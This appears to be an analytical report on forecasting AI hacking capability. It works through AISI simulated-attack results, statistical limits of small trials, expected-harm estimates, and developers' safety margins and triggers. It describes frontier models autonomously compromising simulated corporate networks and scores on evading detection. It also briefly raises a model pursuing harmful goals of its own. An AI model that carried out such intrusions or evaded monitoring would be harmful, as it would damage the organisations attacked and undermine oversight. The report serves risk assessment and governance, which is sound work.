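The average rose fairly steadily between November and April, while complete attacks went from none to 3 in 10. A simple model shows how both can be true. Suppose each of the 32 steps succeeds independently with probability p, and the attack ends at the first failure. The chance of finishing is then p³². A completion rate of 5% requires a success rate of about 91% per step, 20% requires about 95%, and 60% requires about 98%.

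Raising the success rate per step from 91% to 98% requires the failure rate to fall from 8.9% to 1.6%, more than fivefold. A tester who measured single steps would need several hundred trials to distinguish 95% from 98% with confidence. Ten runs of the whole chain can reveal the same improvement because it compounds across the steps.

The model also predicts the average number of steps. The chance of completing at least k steps is pᵏ, and adding up these chances for k from 1 to 32 gives:

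average steps = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

An analyst can therefore work backwards from an average to the completion rate that it implies.

| Average steps | Implied success per step | Implied completion rate | Observed at the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (Opus 4.5) | 92.2% | 8% | 0 of 5 |
| 16 (Opus 4.6) | 95.3% | 22% | 0 of 10 |
| 22 (GPT-5.5) | 97.6% | 46% | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| 22 (Mythos Preview, first version) | 97.6% | 46% | 3 of 10 |

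Every observed rate is below the implied one. Chance could explain any single shortfall, since a model with a true success rate of 22% fails ten times in a row about 9% of the time. Because the shortfall is consistent, some of the later steps are probably harder than the rest. Anterola and colleagues cite an earlier study that identified moving between machines and getting the data out as the bottlenecks.

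In February 2026, an analyst with both Claude results could have used this method to forecast a completion rate of about 35% by April. The average had risen by five steps in about three months, and at that pace it would have reached 19 or 20 by then. The first version of Mythos Preview then finished 3 attempts in 10. The forecast would have been right partly by luck, because the average rose faster than the trend and completions lagged behind the average. A trend drawn through two points in hindsight is also weak support for a method. But counting steps would have given the analyst a reason to expect complete attacks that spring, even though every earlier count of complete attacks was zero.

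### What a run of failures can show

Zero successes don't mean a zero chance of success. A common way to limit the true rate is to find the highest rate at which a run of failures that long would still happen 5% of the time:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Here n is the number of attempts. Fifteen failures in fifteen attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%, and ten in ten with a rate of up to 26%. For the five Opus 4.5 attempts that had the full budget, the upper limit is 45%.

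Anterola and colleagues give the success rate of both Claude Opus models as below 5%. The trials can't establish a rate that low, because doing so would take 59 failures in a row. If the true rate for Opus 4.6 were 25%, an analyst who entered 5% in a fault tree would underestimate the risk fivefold, and none of the results would reveal the error.

Fisher's exact test measures how strong the evidence of a change is. It calculates how often chance alone would give the newer model all the successes if the two models were equally good. For 0 of 10 against 2 of 10, the probability is 24%, which is weak evidence that the newer model is better. For 0 of 10 against 3 of 10 it is 11%, and for 0 of 10 against 6 of 10 it is 0.5%, which is strong evidence. Counting differences in either direction would double each probability.

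The evidence that the first version of Mythos Preview outperforms other models is stronger if we include GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March. GPT-5.4 also had ten attempts at the full budget and never finished. With 3 successes in 10 attempts against 0 in 20, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance falls to 3%.

The improvement from 3 to 6 completions between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck, since chance alone would produce a gain at least that large 18% of the time. Results on Cooling Tower, another range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, make a real improvement more likely. The first version never completed it, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that capability can therefore jump notably without a new model release, and a forecast tied to release dates would miss such a change.

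So the trials are good evidence that models improved between February and May 2026, but little evidence of how steeply. Opus 4.6's ten failures are compatible with a success rate of either 25% or 1%. A rise from 25% to 60% would be an ordinary gain of 1.5 on the logit scale, while a rise from 1% to 60% would be a sharp transition of 5.0.

More attempts on the same range would reduce uncertainty only about that range. Ten runs of The Last Ones show how reliably a model can attack one network, but the same model may always succeed on a second network and always fail on a third. The first version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones three times but got stuck on Cooling Tower. According to AISI, it failed in the ordinary office part of that network, not on the industrial equipment. For an estimate of how many companies are at risk, the sample size is the number of different ranges, which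 was two for most of this period.

### A zero belongs to a token budget

A result of 0 successes in 10 attempts also depends on how long the model is allowed to work. AISI stops each attempt at The Last Ones after a fixed number of tokens, counting everything the model reads, writes and reasons through. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. That figure presumably refers to steps completed, because a completion rate of zero can't rise by a percentage. Under the equal-step model, a 59% gain, from 10 steps to about 16, would raise the completion rate from about 6% to 22%.

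McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined whether a budget of 100 million tokens is enough to show everything a model can do. Three of the five models they studied on The Last Ones were still improving when the budget ran out. The other two had levelled off, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get further however long it worked, while the newer version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

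Their test for continued improvement is easy to pass. It requires only that a tenfold increase in budget would add at least one percentage point, at the rate of improvement seen in the last doubling, from 50 million to 100 million tokens. With five attempts of 32 steps each, a single extra step in one attempt is enough. A higher budget would probably have helped these models, but we can't conclude by how much.

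The effect of extra tokens also varies widely between benchmarks, so an analyst can't measure it on one and apply it to another. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 12 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling an already large budget raised scores by only 0.3 points. Hacking was among the fields where extra tokens helped most. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared were still improving at 50 million tokens.

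A fixed budget is a particular problem for forecasts because newer models make better use of large budgets. On the hacking exercises, they solved problems that older models could not, succeeded more reliably and used fewer tokens on the problems they solved. A trend fitted to low-budget results, such as AISI's cyber time horizon, can therefore understate the rate of progress.

The definition of a basic event should therefore include the budget, as in "the model takes over a small network using up to 100 million tokens." Without that limit, the event has no single probability. The analyst can then choose a budget that fits the attacker being modelled. McFadyen and colleagues suggest looking at both high and low budgets, to see what a well-funded group could do and what almost anyone could do.

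### Zero Energy

In April, AISI expected that undefended networks would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the work took five months. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

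The Last Ones contains a weak route that its builders left for models to find, but in Zero Energy a model has to find one that nobody planned. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results for three OpenAI models on December 1.

| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
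| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Luck is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. By the same 5% rule as before, 11 successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least 76%, and 12 in 12 imply at least 78%. If the two models were equally good, the chance that all three failures would be GPT-5.6 Sol's and none would be GPT-6 Astra's would be 1 in 364, even if Sol had made only three attempts to Astra's 11.

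The result is a less clear measure of progress over time. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but Thesis9 describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so part of the gap may reflect a difference between product lines. AISI also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so its result of zero also depends on the budget it was given.

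Scores for separate hacking skills changed much less between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports a rise from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws. Modest gains on single steps can greatly raise the chance of completing a long attack, like the 32-step one in The Last Ones.

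Several features of Zero Energy made the attack easier than it would be against a real company:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results don't describe the public versions of the models.
- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems watching for an intruder and responding.
- A configuration error gave the models access to protected internal services that they should have had to break in to reach. They still had no passwords.
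- Some of Windows' built-in security features were off because they worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The models had one narrow goal, to gain administrator control of the research part of the network.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, takes most of these from AISI's technical report. Zorz adds that, unlike most companies' networks, this one was small, had no real users or outdated systems, and used no cloud services. Not all of these differences favour the attacker, since a small network is simpler to explore but offers fewer ways in, and the models had no internet access during the test.

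In a fault tree, the configuration error is equivalent to setting the probability of one step under an AND gate to 100%. If a model would break in from outside 40% of the time and always succeed once inside, its overall chance of success would be 40%. The break-in rate can't be estimated from these trials. AISI plans to measure the two parts separately in the next version of the range, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

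Because there are no active defenders, the simulation also leaves out the step of staying undetected long enough to finish. Newer models may have improved least at this step. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. A fault tree that took its probabilities from Zero Energy would show the chance of a successful attack jumping from near zero to near certainty. If the tree also included a step for evading detection, with a probability that stayed at 50%, the chance would rise only to about 50%, which is still a very large increase. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

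Other limits of the test may cause the results to understate what the models can do, and AISI describes them as a lower bound. Better software tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could all improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Zero Energy also shows that such a test can give little warning. Constantin quotes the head of AISI, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and Thesis9 says that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. With The Last Ones, AISI could see the average number of completed steps rise from 11 to 22. A range with no planned route has no fixed list of steps to count, so failed attempts are harder to use as an early warning.

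How the models succeeded also illustrates NASA's warning that a fault tree contains only the routes its author thought realistic. AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. Better estimates for the listed routes would not have accounted for the routes these models found.

### From completion rates to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues use the results from The Last Ones to estimate harm in dollars. For each kind of attack, they calculate:

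expected annual harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average damage when one does. The estimated harm from AI is the difference between the harm with and without AI, summed over all kinds of attack and multiplied by an exposure factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for a model whose parameters anyone can download.

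For a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview, the total is $67.9 billion of additional harm a year, but few of the inputs come from measurements.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Damage from cybercrime without AI, $500 billion a year | A published estimate with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| 60% success rate for mid-level attackers | 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones |
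| Division of the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack | Authors' assumption, fitted to give the right total |
| Success rates for other attackers | Authors' assumption |
| Extra attacks because of AI | Authors' assumption |
| Damage per successful attack | Authors' assumption that AI does not change it |
| Benefit of AI to defenders | Authors' assumption of zero |
| Exposure factors | Authors' assumption |

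All the dollar figures are proportional to the $500 billion. At the ends of its interval, the additional harm would be about $14 billion or $136 billion. This range reflects uncertainty in only that input, because Anterola and colleagues have not yet run a Monte Carlo simulation on the others. They describe the result as a first illustration of the method and call for expert elicitation and incident data to replace their assumptions.

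About $50 billion of the total, or 73%, comes from common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, which have little to do with complete attacks on company networks. The trials provide no direct evidence about these crimes. Anterola and colleagues judge that defenders use AI most widely against them. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from these crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

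The trials measure the success rate for mid-level attackers, but even this estimate is uncertain when samples are small. Suppose such attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs the victim $1 million, and AI raises the success rate from 20% to 60%. The additional harm is $400 million a year. But 6 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, which would put the additional harm between about $60 million and $680 million. The highest plausible success rate is 3.4 times the lowest, but the highest additional harm is about 11 times the lowest, because the $200 million of harm expected without AI is subtracted from both totals.

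The 60% also comes from an easier attack than the one in the harm estimate. On The Last Ones, the model already has access to the network and nobody tries to stop it. If an attacker gets into a company's network 20% of the time, the chance of a complete attack falls from 60% to 12%, before accounting for defenders. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that The Last Ones doesn't measure how often real crimes succeed, but use it as the best public substitute.

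Anterola and colleagues' formula will also become less sensitive to new models. A model that always finished The Last Ones would raise P from 60% to 100%, which can increase the harm from AI-assisted attacks by no more than two-thirds. If later models were more dangerous still, the formula could reflect that only through the number of attacks or the damage from each. The authors hold the damage fixed and treat the extra attacks as a fraction of today's number. They accept that this fraction could be far too low once models can run attacks without people, since the number of attacks might then depend on computing power instead of the number of criminals.

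## How developers and regulators use unstable forecasts

Developers and regulators have to make decisions using unreliable forecasts. They mostly use safety margins and triggers. A safety margin means acting while a model is still below a dangerous level of capability, and a trigger is a test result that brings in stricter protections. If capability rises sharply, a model can cross the whole margin between one test and the next. The stricter protections then also come late, because the test can only detect a dangerous model that already exists.

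### The legal duty to forecast

The clearest duty to forecast comes from the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must divide serious risks into tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier its model hasn't reached. It must then provide "estimates of timelines" for when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far.

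The estimates can be "time ranges or probability distributions", and the company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties. A distribution lets a company forecast two cases, such as a 30% chance that the next model passes the tier and a 70% chance that no model does for another year. But a company could also write "one to three years", which would give a regulator very little information.

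Under the Code, companies also decide in advance when to run short automated tests, based on time, training compute or stage of development, and they carry out a full assessment before release. Their safety margin has to allow for weak testing, improvements after the test and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, they have to deal with it before they proceed, so a forecast alone can delay a release.

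Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first requests for information on August 24. Companies must give the Office their full safety frameworks, but Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that they don't have to disclose choices such as what counts as a conclusive test. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it. The experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow the latest AI developments, and they recommended a foresight unit.

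Anterola and colleagues note that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, penalizes a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. A company that promises a narrow margin can therefore comply by keeping to it.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once included an explicit margin. The May 2025 version let the company release a model under its existing protections if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next policy threshold. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect on July 8, provides for regular risk reports and a roadmap of planned safeguards. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as one limitation of its analysis of misaligned models that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

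The policies differ in whether a forecast alone can trigger a threshold. The table compares their wording on AI that speeds up AI research, using quotations from Anterola and colleagues. The exact dates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

| Policy | Operative words | Is a forecast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" | Yes, because of "or expect" |
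| OpenAI, version 2 (April 15, 2025) | a generation of improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, "sustainably for several months" | Apparently not |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 22, 2025) | "Has been used to accelerate AI development" | No |

Repeat testing is common in companies' written safety policies. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review of twelve companies' policies, nine of which specify how often to test.

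Companies have created a safety margin by treating uncertain results as positive. In 2025, OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biological risk, but applied the corresponding protections anyway. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. This guards against underestimating the model being tested, but it doesn't allow for how much more capable the next one will be.

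### How wide a margin has to be

Suppose a company sets its policy threshold at a 50% success rate on a simulated attack, and that a single generation can raise success from 1% to 60%. That is a gain of 5.0 on the logit scale. To be sure of staying below 50% after such a gain, a model has to start at least 5.0 below the 50% point, where the logit is zero:

success rate at which to act = 1/(1 + exp(5.0)) = 0.67%

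The company would have to strengthen its protections once a model succeeded about once in 150 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a model was still below that level, testers would need 447 failures in a row. Van Adrichem and colleagues calculate that one attempt at a long simulated attack costs $3,000 to $5,000, so a single round of 447 attempts would cost between $1.3 million and $2.2 million.

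Testing more often makes the margin more manageable, provided that ability rises evenly between tests.

| Tests per generation | Largest gain between tests (logits) | Success rate at which to act | Failures in a row needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.67% | 447 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.6% | 38 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 22% | 12 |

If the whole gain comes between two tests, the company needs the full margin however often it tests. It also needs time to build the protections. If building them takes half a generation and the gain is steady, a company that tests four times per generation has to allow 1.25 logits for the gain between tests and 2.5 for the gain during building. With this total margin of 3.75 logits, it must act at a probability of 2.3% instead of 22%.

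Testing after fixed increases in compute has a similar problem, because the right interval depends on the slope of the task-success curve. If a company tests after every fourfold increase, the slopes that Ruan and colleagues fitted imply that it should act at a 23% success rate for unscrambling words but at 3.5% for three-digit subtraction. For a new kind of danger, nobody knows the slope until some models have begun to succeed.

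A company can also gain time by slowing down. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep pace. During a pause, the company still has to protect its unreleased models from theft.

### When the warning signs are missing

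According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), developers usually look for precursor abilities, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous one, and treat their absence as a sign that they can safely train a larger model. The early policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both discussed this gap between precursor and danger, sometimes called a safety buffer. Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that no amount of testing can justify such a buffer.

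The buffer can fail in several ways. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be smaller than the interval between tests. The two may also appear together because something else, such as a new training method, produced both. Or the model may do the dangerous task in an unexpected way that doesn't require the precursor.

A companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), sets out the assumptions behind a forecast of this kind. They include that the precursor is necessary, that the gap is large enough, and that testers are tracking every input that improves models, including data and algorithms. A model will probably write basic programs before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet justify such orderings rigorously. They want developers to publish and defend their assumptions, outside experts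 to review them, and regulators to stop development if the defence is inadequate. If they are right that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, applying their rule strictly would stop much of the work on the most advanced models.

Their best evidence concerns test effort. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt. This gain of 3.8 logits, without any new training, exceeds even the 3.75 margin in the example above.

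Later results support the argument for some tasks more than others. In The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks, the precursor appeared as a rising count of completed steps. Zero Energy, another of the simulated attacks, had no fixed steps to count. A developer can't be sure in advance which of these cases a new danger will resemble.

How much a missed warning matters also depends on the kind of harm. If the danger is that criminals will misuse a model, a thorough test before release can still catch an ability nobody predicted, as long as no one has already stolen the model. Barnett and Thiergart are more worried about a model that pursues harmful goals of its own, which could do damage during training or internal use, before the final test.

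### Keeping score

Supporters of forecasting can reply that a forecast doesn't have to be certain if the errors of past forecasts are known. For example, a company whose earlier forecasts were up to 2 logits too low could widen its margin by at least 2 logits. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a good track record would justify some confidence, but they wrote in 2024 that none existed and that there might be too few model generations left to build one before models become dangerous.

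Small samples make it hard to detect inaccurate forecasts. If a forecaster gives each new generation a 10% chance of passing a policy threshold and the true chance is 30%, there is a 17% chance that none of the next five will pass, in which case the forecasts would look accurate. Forecasting many tasks for each model provides more data, but less than the number of tasks suggests, because one wrong capability score makes all of that model's forecasts wrong.

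No leading developer appears to have published, before training a model, the probability that it would have a dangerous capability, and then reported whether it did. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast covered only short programming problems, and the company published it together with the outcome.

The nearest case for a dangerous capability is OpenAI's Astra model. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for hacking, the level at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet it. The warning was correct, but it gave no probability, came only two weeks before the conclusion, and relied on evidence about the model itself.

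Changes to the policies also make forecasts hard to score. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold, but if its definition changes between the forecast and the result, the forecaster should also score the result against the old definition.

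Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* already lists former safeguard goals with their target dates and outcomes. In February 2026, the company had "moderate confidence" that by January 1, 2027 it could build an internal method that matched its outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. It finished the method on October 6. The same format would work for capability forecasts if the company replaced "moderate confidence" with a percentage.

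Developers could also revise a forecast during training by testing checkpoints, saved copies of the partly trained model. The tests that the EU Code requires before release could supply the data. Khatri and colleagues showed that the first half of a reinforcement learning run can predict the second half, but no developer seems to have published a harm forecast updated this way.

### A trigger at the first complete attack

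Because forecasts may miss a sharp transition, Anterola and colleagues propose triggering stricter protections without relying on a forecast. The protections would begin when the lower end of a confidence interval for a model's completion rate on The Last Ones is above zero. Testers would fix the budget at 100 million tokens, use the same software setup each time, and announce the number of attempts in advance.

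A common rule would treat companies more evenly. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for hacking in April 2026 and added protections. Mythos Preview did better on the same cyber range but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no threshold for hacking. Version 2.2 had postponed defining one, and version 3.0 dropped the category. The policy has other triggers. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has since activated part of the policy.

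A single lucky completion can satisfy Anterola and colleagues' rule, even though they use a confidence interval to prevent that. The rule requires the lower end of the interval to be above zero, and with their type of interval it is whenever there is at least one complete attack. For 1 success in 10 attempts, the lower end is 0.25%. Requiring it to exceed 1% would exclude one success in 10 but include two, for which the lower end is 2.5%. Anterola and colleagues preferred zero because any other number is harder to defend.

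One success is arguably enough to justify the trigger, since it shows that the model can complete the attack. The greater concern is that tests will miss a model that can. A model that completes the attack in 10% of attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten in a row and not setting off the trigger. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to 4%. Tests can also miss a model that fails with 100 million tokens but would succeed with more.

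A more basic weakness is that the trigger responds only after the change. The first completion is an early warning if success rises gradually, but after a sharp transition like the one on Zero Energy, the first model to set off the trigger may succeed almost every time. A rule based on partial progress would respond sooner. For example, a trigger set at an average of 16 of the 32 steps would have flagged Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about two months before the first complete attacks. However, that threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and the rule wouldn't work on a range with no fixed steps.

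Anterola and colleagues also propose higher levels for models that discover software flaws by themselves and for models that break into well-defended targets. Each level needs a test that current models still fail, so testers have to keep building harder tests.

### A trigger based on the pace of progress

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues suggest measuring the pace of progress itself. They calculate how fast a company's best capability score has risen since an earlier model:

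r = (new score − earlier score)/(time between them)

The trigger applies if the rate of progress, r, is at least five times the company's normal rate and the two models are at least three months apart. These numbers were chosen to reconcile the companies' policies. Three months at five times the normal rate adds one extra year's worth of progress, the same as a year at double the normal rate.

Mythos Preview didn't meet this condition. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the normal rate of about 16, which was based on two earlier Claude models. Mythos Preview would have had to score about 175 to set off the trigger.

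The model that went from no complete attacks to several would therefore have set off the first trigger but not the second. This shows how much an overall score can miss, although the second trigger isn't meant to detect hacking ability. With the steep slope of 20 used earlier, success on a task would rise from under 1% to 50% while the public index rose by only about 6 points.

This trigger is also backward-looking, as its authors acknowledge. The new model's score reflects work done before that model could help with research, so any acceleration it causes will show up only in its successors' scores. A company could delay a release to make its progress look slower, and a faster rise in scores might come from extra compute instead of automated research. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify more protection whatever its cause.

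The result also depends heavily on which rate of progress counts as normal. Epoch AI's industry-wide rate from before April 2024 was about 8 points a year. By that standard, Mythos Preview's progress would be 5.4 times normal and would set off the trigger, although the comparison is rough because Anthropic's index uses different benchmarks. Companies and regulators would therefore have to agree on the normal rate before they see the next model's score.
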